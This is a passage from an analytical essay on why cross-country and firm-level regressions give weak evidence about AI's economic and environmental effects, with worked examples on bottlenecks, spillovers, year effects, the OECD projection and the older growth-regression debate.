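Bottlenecks reduce the gain further. Suppose that writing code takes 30 percent of the time in a software project, and AI makes programmers 56 percent more productive at it, a figure that the OECD's economists cite for coding. The time for the whole project falls to:

0.70 + 0.30 / 1.56 = 0.89

The team can therefore complete about 12 percent more projects, not 56 percent more. If one overworked security department must also approve every project, the team may complete no more projects than before.

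Firms can also gain at the expense of rivals. Suppose two advertising agencies each have 50 clients and ten employees. One adopts AI, writes better pitches and takes five clients from the other. Clients per employee rise by 10 percent at the first agency and fall by 10 percent at the second. A study comparing them would find a 20-point advantage from AI, although the two agencies together serve as many clients as before.

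The J-curve described earlier can also hide gains in the first years of adoption. An updated international standard for national accounts will cover more intangible assets, such as data, but the OECD doesn't expect figures for enough countries to allow cross-country comparisons before the early 2030s.

### Why national gains can exceed firm gains

Comparisons between firms can also miss part of the benefit, because AI may help firms that don't use it. Suppose adopters become 4 percent more productive and pass some of the gain on through cheaper or better services, which makes other firms 1 percent more productive. A comparison of the two groups would show a gain of only 3 percent. If half of the economy adopts AI, the national gain is 2.5 percent, but multiplying the measured gain by one half gives only 1.5 percent.

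New products create a similar problem. A company founded to sell an AI product has no earlier productivity to compare with. If AI helps a laboratory find a new drug, much of the benefit goes to patients and hospitals. Some benefits never appear in GDP because many people use AI services for free. The OECD describes experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would want to give up AI. The results suggest that the benefits to consumers grew substantially between July 2025 and March 2026.

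National data include gains that spread from one domestic firm to another, and when clients move between domestic firms, one firm's gain offsets the other's loss. If researchers could solve the problems of measurement and confounding, country regressions would therefore estimate national effects more directly than firm data can. But year effects would still remove any gains that reach all countries equally.

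### The OECD projection

Economists can also estimate AI's national effects from its effects on individual tasks. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, projects that AI will raise annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over ten years, depending on the country. After ten years, incomes would be about 1 to 10 percent higher than without AI.

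They begin with the gain in each industry of each country:

industry gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × increase in adoption

An exposed task is one that a person can do much faster with AI. The study sets the gain per task at 30 percent, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates it found. It starts from current adoption rates and assumes that AI spreads as computers and the internet did. It then puts the industry gains into a model of trade between 76 economies to calculate how prices, production and incomes adjust.

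Filippucci and colleagues call the 30 percent figure conservative, but it is well above the average in the larger collection by Coupé and Wu. The table shows how much this difference matters for a hypothetical industry in which AI can help with 40 percent of tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points.

| Gain per task | Gain after ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Filippucci and colleagues) | 4.8% | 0.47% |
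| 17% (Coupé and Wu, preferred) | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 7.4% (Coupé and Wu, FAT-PET) | 1.2% | 0.12% |

The projected gains would be about 50 percent larger if AI spread as fast as mobile phones did, and about 40 percent smaller if it spread as slowly as electricity. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief 2024), an earlier paper that used a similar method, projected that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Acemoglu, whose approach the paper adapted, projected less than 0.1.

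The model includes some of the spillovers that firm studies miss. Countries can benefit from AI abroad through cheaper imports, which account for up to half of the gains in Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD. But cheaper foreign services also compete with a country's own exports, so a country gains little if it is the only one that doesn't adopt AI.

The United States, Switzerland and Britain come out near the top of the projection because they have large service industries that AI can help and, in the American case, high adoption. The model assumes that both raise productivity, so the projection is not evidence that AI has already raised incomes. The model leaves out the cost of producing AI, limits on energy supply and any change in the share of people who work. It also doesn't cover AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks, which could bring much faster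 growth. Its advantage over a country regression is that readers can see each assumption and replace any they disagree with.

### Comparison with the country regressions

Tying each estimate to a specific change makes the estimates easier to compare. The first three rows of the table come from country regressions.

| Source | Change in AI | Productivity or income |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzales | Twice as many patents per person | +0.18 points a year |
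| Parteka and Kordalska | Twice the stock of publications | +1.7 points a year |
| Shin and Kang | 20 points more firms using AI | +0.88 points a year |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 points more firms using AI | +0.8 percent, once |
| Executives in four countries | Actual use over three years | +0.29 percent in total |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Projected adoption over ten years | +0.1 to 0.95 points a year |

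The rows for Shin and Kang and for Aldasoro and colleagues describe the same change in adoption. Over the six years that Shin and Kang studied, an extra 0.88 percentage points a year adds up to more than 5 percent, over six times the gain implied by the firm estimate. Firms that use AI are larger than average, so 20 percent of firms might employ 40 percent of workers, but that would only raise the firm-based figure to 1.6 percent. Spillovers would have to be more than twice as large as the direct effect to explain the rest. More likely, countries with high adoption grew faster for other reasons.

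Parteka and Kordalska's result on AI publications is implausible on its own. It also implies that doubling a country's AI papers before 2018 raised growth by more than Filippucci and colleagues expect from ten years of modern AI in any country.

Gonzales's estimate implies that a country whose AI patents per person doubled three times would grow 0.55 percentage points faster every year, slightly more than executives expect from AI over the next three years. The data end in 2019, when few firms used AI. By contrast, Parteka and Kordalska's patent-based estimates are near zero, which is consistent with the small gains in the firm studies, but they are too imprecise to provide a strong test.

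The local evidence gives some support to the country studies that report higher emissions. Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that total emissions rise in commuting zones, mainly through scale, which resembles the rebound effect that Danish and Khan propose. But Danish and Khan, like Al-Nafrah, report higher emissions per person, while the commuting zones show a clear per-person increase only in emissions from electricity.

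This evidence gives less support to country studies that report reductions in emissions. Majeed and colleagues hold GDP fixed, so the closest comparison is the European panel of emissions per euro of output, which finds no clear effect but can't rule out a moderate reduction. Neither that panel nor the commuting zone study tests for the turning point that Luo and colleagues report. Bonfiglioli and colleagues could test for one by letting the slope differ between commuting zones with few and many computing jobs, and their 722 zones give them far more data than any country panel.

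## From a coefficient to a claim about advanced AI

Cross-country regressions provide little evidence on whether to speed up or slow down the development of advanced AI. They use data on older technology, and they compare countries with one another, whereas a change in the pace of AI development would affect almost every country at once.

Getting from "countries with more robots had lower emissions" to "faster AI development will cut emissions" takes five steps:

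1. The association isn't the result of chance or selective reporting.
2. The robots caused the lower emissions.
3. An effect found by comparing countries also holds for the world as a whole.
4. Advanced AI affects emissions in the same way as the robots did.
5. The proposed policy would change AI in the way that it varied in the data.

Most of the country studies already have trouble with the first two steps. The claim that "slowing AI will cost growth" needs the same five steps, plus an assumption about how long the loss lasts. Suppose AI would raise income by one percent of its current level every year for ten years and then have no further effect. A one-year delay would lower income by one percent of its current level in each of those ten years, and the loss would then end. A regression of growth on AI patents can't distinguish this temporary loss from a permanent one.

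### What authors recommend

Luo and colleagues, who measure AI by counting industrial robots, recommend freer trade and government support for "energy-efficient data centers, green computing solutions" and renewable power for digital systems. Al-Nafrah reports that AI activity is associated with higher emissions, describes this as "confirming the presence of a Digital Rebound Effect", and argues for joint governance of environmental and digital policy. But confirming a rebound effect would require evidence that AI made something cheaper or more efficient and that people then used more of it.

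In the conclusion, Gonzales refers to a "positive and significant impact" of AI patenting on growth. Gonzales makes no explicit policy recommendation, but a reader could easily turn this into an argument for faster AI development.

Older regressions on economic growth influenced policy. *Policymakers Beware* (Rodríguez, 2007) reports that governments and advisers widely used the results to shape economic policy in developing countries. *Growth Empirics and Reality* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) gives the example of the economist Robert Barro, who concluded from such a regression that "more democracy is not the key to economic growth". Barro advised rich countries to export their economic systems to poor ones rather than their political systems.

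### What year effects remove

Suppose the world consists of two countries, Maker and User. Over a decade, Maker's AI patents rise from 0 to 10 per million people. User develops no AI, but its companies use Maker's AI over the internet. AI cuts emissions by 3 percent in each country, for example by helping engineers run power grids, but Maker's data centres add 1 percent to its emissions.

| Country | Change in AI patents | Worldwide effect on emissions | Local effect | Total change |
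|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | +10 | −3% | +1% | −2% |
| User | 0 | −3% | 0 | −3% |

Year effects subtract the average change, which is +5 patents and −2.5 percent. This leaves Maker with +5 patents and +0.5 percent, and User with −5 and −0.5. The coefficient is (5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5) / (25 + 25) = 0.1, so each additional patent per million people is associated with 0.1 percent higher emissions. AI appears to raise emissions even though it lowered them in both countries.

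If the worldwide effect were +3 percent or −30 percent, the coefficient would still be 0.1. The reason is clear from an equation that includes both effects:

outcome(i,t) = β × AI(i,t) + γ × world AI(t) + country effect(i) + year effect(t) + error(i,t)

World AI is the average across all countries, so it has the same value for every country in a given year, and the year effect absorbs γ × world AI(t) completely. If every country's AI rose by one unit, the outcome would change by β + γ, but the regression estimates only β. In the example, β is 0.1 and γ is −0.6, so one more patent per million people everywhere would cut emissions by 0.5 percent.

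Leaving out the year effects doesn't solve the problem, because the AI coefficient would then also pick up everything else that changed over the decade, such as cheaper solar panels.

Research on climate change shows how much this can matter. Earlier studies used changes in local temperature within countries and estimated that one degree of warming reduces GDP by 1 to 3 percent. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) used natural fluctuations in global temperature instead and estimated a long-run loss of more than 20 percent of world GDP. It attributes the difference to extreme weather, which follows global temperature more closely than local temperature.

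The EDHEC Climate Institute considers this approach useful for testing whether local studies miss shocks that countries share or that spread through supply chains. But the institute says a single global effect hides the differences between places. The global approach also has far less data, since there is only one global temperature each year.

This approach would be even harder to use for AI. Global temperature moves up and down naturally around its trend, but AI capabilities have mostly risen, along with many other things that affect emissions and growth.

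Trade adds another complication because AI in one country can help or harm others. In the projection by Filippucci and colleagues, a country that alone adopts no AI gets cheaper imports but loses exports. In a regression comparing this country with the adopters, its lost exports would make AI's benefit to them look larger, and its cheaper imports would make that benefit look smaller.

Countries may also learn to use AI from their trading partners. If this learning is strong, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that it could triple the productivity gains in some Latin American members of the OECD. Luo and colleagues similarly suggest that trade weakens the association between robots and the environment because open economies can import cleaner technology instead of relying on AI at home. If so, a country's own AI figure is a poor measure of how much it gains from AI.

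### From factory robots to AI agents

By 2026, AI agents could write software and carry out long research tasks with little supervision. Luo and colleagues count factory robots, and Gonzales uses patent data that end in 2019, so both measure older technology.

Neither equation has a clear way to account for AI agents. A company that deploys a thousand coding agents adds no robots, so Luo and colleagues' equation predicts no effect on the environment. In Gonzales's main fixed-effects estimate, a doubling of AI patents per person is associated with 0.18 percentage points more growth a year, and a thousandfold increase with 1.8 points. The data can't show whether advanced AI is closer to a doubling of older patents or a thousandfold increase.

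The shape of the curve also matters more outside the range of the data. In Luo and colleagues' U-shaped equation, every doubling of robots beyond the turning point brings a larger environmental benefit than the one before, without limit. This pattern comes from the squared term they chose, and no data on very large robot stocks support it.

Brock and Durlauf explain the general problem with the statistical idea of exchangeability. Roughly, pooling countries in one regression assumes that, after accounting for the included variables, it makes no difference which country an observation comes from. They doubt, for instance, that a change in civil liberties would affect growth equally in Russia and the United States. Predicting the effects of advanced AI from such a regression requires the stronger assumption that a country using AI agents in 2030 will behave like one that bought welding robots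 in 2005.

Even a single technology can have different effects in different countries. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that information technology added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, but much less in other OECD countries, particularly in Europe. A regression on European data would therefore have predicted the US gains poorly.

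The true effects of advanced AI could be much larger or much smaller than the published coefficients. If AI speeds up research in every field, growth could rise far more than it did with earlier software. If electricity, regulation or slow physical work holds AI back, the gains could be modest. The effect on emissions is just as uncertain, because AI could improve clean energy technology while data centres burn more gas.

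Citing the near-zero patent estimates of Parteka and Kordalska to argue that slowing AI would have no economic cost is therefore the same mistake as citing Gonzales to argue that the cost would be large.

### Policies are not the variables in the regression

Finance & Development (2006), the International Monetary Fund's magazine, observed that policymakers want to know "the likely consequences of concrete public sector actions" and that research on growth was far from providing this. Governments can't directly set a country's "AI development", but they can subsidise equipment, fund research or restrict what companies do, and each changes something different.

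| Policy | What it changes directly | Likely effect on robots | Likely effect on AI patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for industrial robots | The price firms pay | More | Little |
| Tax break for AI patents | The reward for filing | Little | More, partly from relabelled inventions |
| Limit on training large models | The abilities of the newest models | Little | Unclear |

The robot subsidy comes closest to the variable in the regression, but its effect per robot may still differ from the coefficient. Some of the money goes to firms that would have bought robots anyway. The additional robots go to firms that didn't find them worthwhile at full price, so these robots probably raise productivity by less than average. The government also has to raise the money through taxes or borrowing.

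A tax break could increase the number of patents without increasing AI use. If companies started describing ordinary software inventions as "machine learning" to qualify, Gonzales's patent count would rise.

A limit on training would bind only a few companies in a few countries but would affect users almost everywhere. Most of its effect would be common to all countries, so year effects would absorb it. No country in the historical panels had a comparable limit.

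Luo and colleagues' trade recommendation has a similar weakness. In their published coefficients, more trade is associated with a better environmental ratio, whatever the number of robots. But they measure trade as all exports and imports as a share of GDP, including oil and cars. Removing a tariff on heat pumps would barely change that total, yet it could matter more for the environment than a large increase in other trade.

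Governments also choose policies in response to how the economy is doing. Rodrik (2012), in *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies*, argues that when they do this systematically, a regression of growth on policy provides no evidence about whether the policy works.

Suppose one unit of an AI subsidy raises growth by one percentage point. Three governments want 2 percent growth, and each spends enough to close half the gap between that target and the growth it would have had without the subsidy.

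| Country | Growth without subsidy | Subsidy | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 | 1% |
| B | 1% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| C | 2% | 0 | 2% |

A regression of actual growth on the subsidy gives a coefficient of −1, although the true effect is +1. If the governments closed the whole gap, all three countries would grow by 2 percent and the coefficient would be zero. The AI variable can have the same problem. Al-Nafrah's index, for example, includes national AI strategies, which governments may adopt because they are worried about growth.

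### The dispute over growth regressions

Economists argued over many of these problems in the 1990s, when they were using country data to explain why some economies grow faster than others. Theory did little to narrow their choice of variables. Brock and Durlauf note that researchers had proposed more than 90 causes of growth but had at most about 120 countries to test them on. The explanations are compatible (schooling and trade can both matter), so evidence for one is no reason to drop the rest.

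Levine and Renelt, in *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions*, tested how much the results depended on the choice of controls. They used a method called extreme bounds analysis:

1. Choose a variable to test, such as government spending.
2. Run a regression that includes it, a few standard controls and up to three other variables from a long list.
3. Repeat this for every combination of the other variables.
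4. In each regression, calculate the coefficient minus two standard errors and the coefficient plus two standard errors.
5. Take the lowest and highest of all these values. If zero lies between them, the result is "fragile".

Levine and Renelt found that policy as a whole seemed to be related to growth, but that almost no individual policy indicator had a strong independent relationship with it. Their main robust result was that countries that invested a larger share of GDP grew faster.

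Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, replied that the extreme bounds test was too strict, because a single unfavourable regression among thousands is enough to fail a variable. He ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables, then repeated them with investment as an additional control. All but one of the variables failed the test. The exception was the share of Confucians in the population, which mostly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Some of the variables that failed were significant in more than 90 percent of their regressions, and others in less than 1 percent.

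Sala-i-Martin instead looked at the whole distribution of estimates, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better. A variable passed if at least 95 percent of its distribution was on one side of zero, and 21 of the 59 did. Sala-i-Martin acknowledges that a regression may fit better because growth influences one of its explanatory variables, so the weights can favour biased estimates.

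The list of 21 is also less useful to governments than it sounds. At least 13 describe a country's region, latitude, religion or political conditions, such as war and the rule of law, and governments can't change some of these, including latitude.

Brock and Durlauf object to both methods because a real cause of growth can look fragile. If good universities lead to more AI, and AI raises growth, adding a measure of universities to the regression can make the AI coefficient unstable because universities and AI are correlated, even though AI is the direct cause. A spurious coefficient can also remain stable under every combination of controls if none of them measures the true confounder.

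Easterly (2003), in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, found that the apparent effects of national policies depended on the countries with the most extreme policies. AI panels may have the same problem, because a few countries have very large robot stocks and others have almost none.

The dispute set a standard that AI studies could easily meet. Luo and colleagues add one new control, the urban share of the population, as a robustness check. A modern computer could quickly run the regression with every combination of twenty plausible controls, and readers could then see the full range of results.

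### How much one significant result should change a belief

Ioannidis (2019), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the probability that a statistically significant finding is true:

probability = power × R / (power × R + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those researchers test. Power is the chance that a study detects a true effect, and α is the chance that it reports an effect when none exists.

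Suppose researchers test 200 hypotheses of the form "AI raises growth", of which 100 are true, with 50 percent power. The usual 5 percent test is two-sided, so α is 2.5 percent for a significant *positive* result. On average, the researchers will find 50 true effects and 2.5 false ones, so the probability that a positive finding is true is 50 / 52.5, or 95 percent.

The calculation changes if researchers or journals also turn some of the other results into positive ones. Ioannidis extends the model to include this, and John D. Cook, who writes a blog on applied mathematics, explains the additional term as the proportion of otherwise negative results that end up reported as positive. If that proportion is one half, the numbers are:

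| | Positive results from 100 true hypotheses | Positive results from 100 false hypotheses | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50 | 2.5 | 95% |
| Half of other results turned positive | 75 | 51.25 | 59% |

With this much bias, a significant result raises the probability only from 50 to 59 percent. The proportion of one half is an assumption, and the selection measured in research on robots can't be converted directly into this proportion. If it were one fifth, the probability would rise to 73 percent.

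The reader's prior belief also matters. A sceptic who gives the hypothesis a 10 percent chance should raise that to 69 percent after a positive result if there is no bias, but only to 14 percent if bias makes half of the results that would otherwise not be positive come out positive.

Faulty standard errors have a similar effect. In simulations by Chudik and colleagues, a common panel method wrongly rejected the true value 39 percent of the time with 20 countries and 20 years. If about half of those false rejections are positive, α is roughly 20 percent. With power still at 50 percent and no other bias, the probability would be 71 percent. A second paper with the same flaw and much of the same data would add little, because its errors would tend to have the same sign.

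All of these probabilities are for the hypothesis the study tested, for example that countries with more AI patents grow faster. They don't apply to the claim that a limit on training would reduce world growth, because that claim also depends on the later steps.

### Sound uses

Brock and Durlauf think country regressions can still help find patterns that lead to new theories or suggest which countries to study in detail. For example, if emissions fell much faster in one country than in others with similar robot growth, a researcher could look at its factories and power stations to find out why.

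Regressions can also describe the past. "OECD countries that added more robots had smaller falls in emissions" is a useful fact if the data are right, whatever the cause.

They can also help check extreme claims. The 95 percent interval around Gonzales's main fixed-effects estimate implies that a doubling of AI patents per person is associated with 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points more growth a year. Someone who claims that such a doubling gave countries an extra 2 points of growth over their peers would have to explain why most of that effect doesn't appear in the estimate. This check works only for past differences between countries, so it can't rule out a large worldwide effect or a large effect of future AI.

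### When a decision cannot wait

The best argument for using weak evidence is that governments have to decide anyway. Waiting for twenty years of data on AI agents is a decision to leave policy unchanged until then. If officials ignore every flawed study, they are left with their own intuitions and those of lobbyists, which may be worse.

Brock and Durlauf therefore want researchers to estimate a policy's likely consequences and the probability of each, so that policymakers can weigh them by how much they matter. A test of statistical significance doesn't provide these estimates. They also criticise the habit of treating an insignificant coefficient as evidence that a policy is unimportant.

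Suppose an AI training programme for workers costs 0.1 percent of GDP, and a regression estimates its benefit at 0.3 percent with a standard error of 0.25. The t-value is only 1.2, but rejecting the programme for that reason would mean treating the benefit as zero when the best estimate is three times the cost.

The officials should also use what they knew beforehand. If they expected no benefit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, they should give that expectation and the estimate equal weight. The combined estimate is then 0.15 percent, which is still more than the cost.

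This calculation assumes that the regression is unbiased. If confounding could shift the estimate by 0.5 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation), the regression should get only a sixth of the weight. The expected benefit then falls to 0.05 percent, half the cost, and the programme no longer looks worthwhile. For most country studies of AI, a realistic allowance for bias would affect the decision more than the standard error does.

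The decision also depends on what happens if the estimate is wrong. A government can cancel a training programme after two years, so even weak evidence may justify a trial, especially if the government starts in randomly chosen regions. Decisions about the pace of advanced AI may be much harder to reverse, and they could cause harms that a regression on GDP or emissions doesn't measure.
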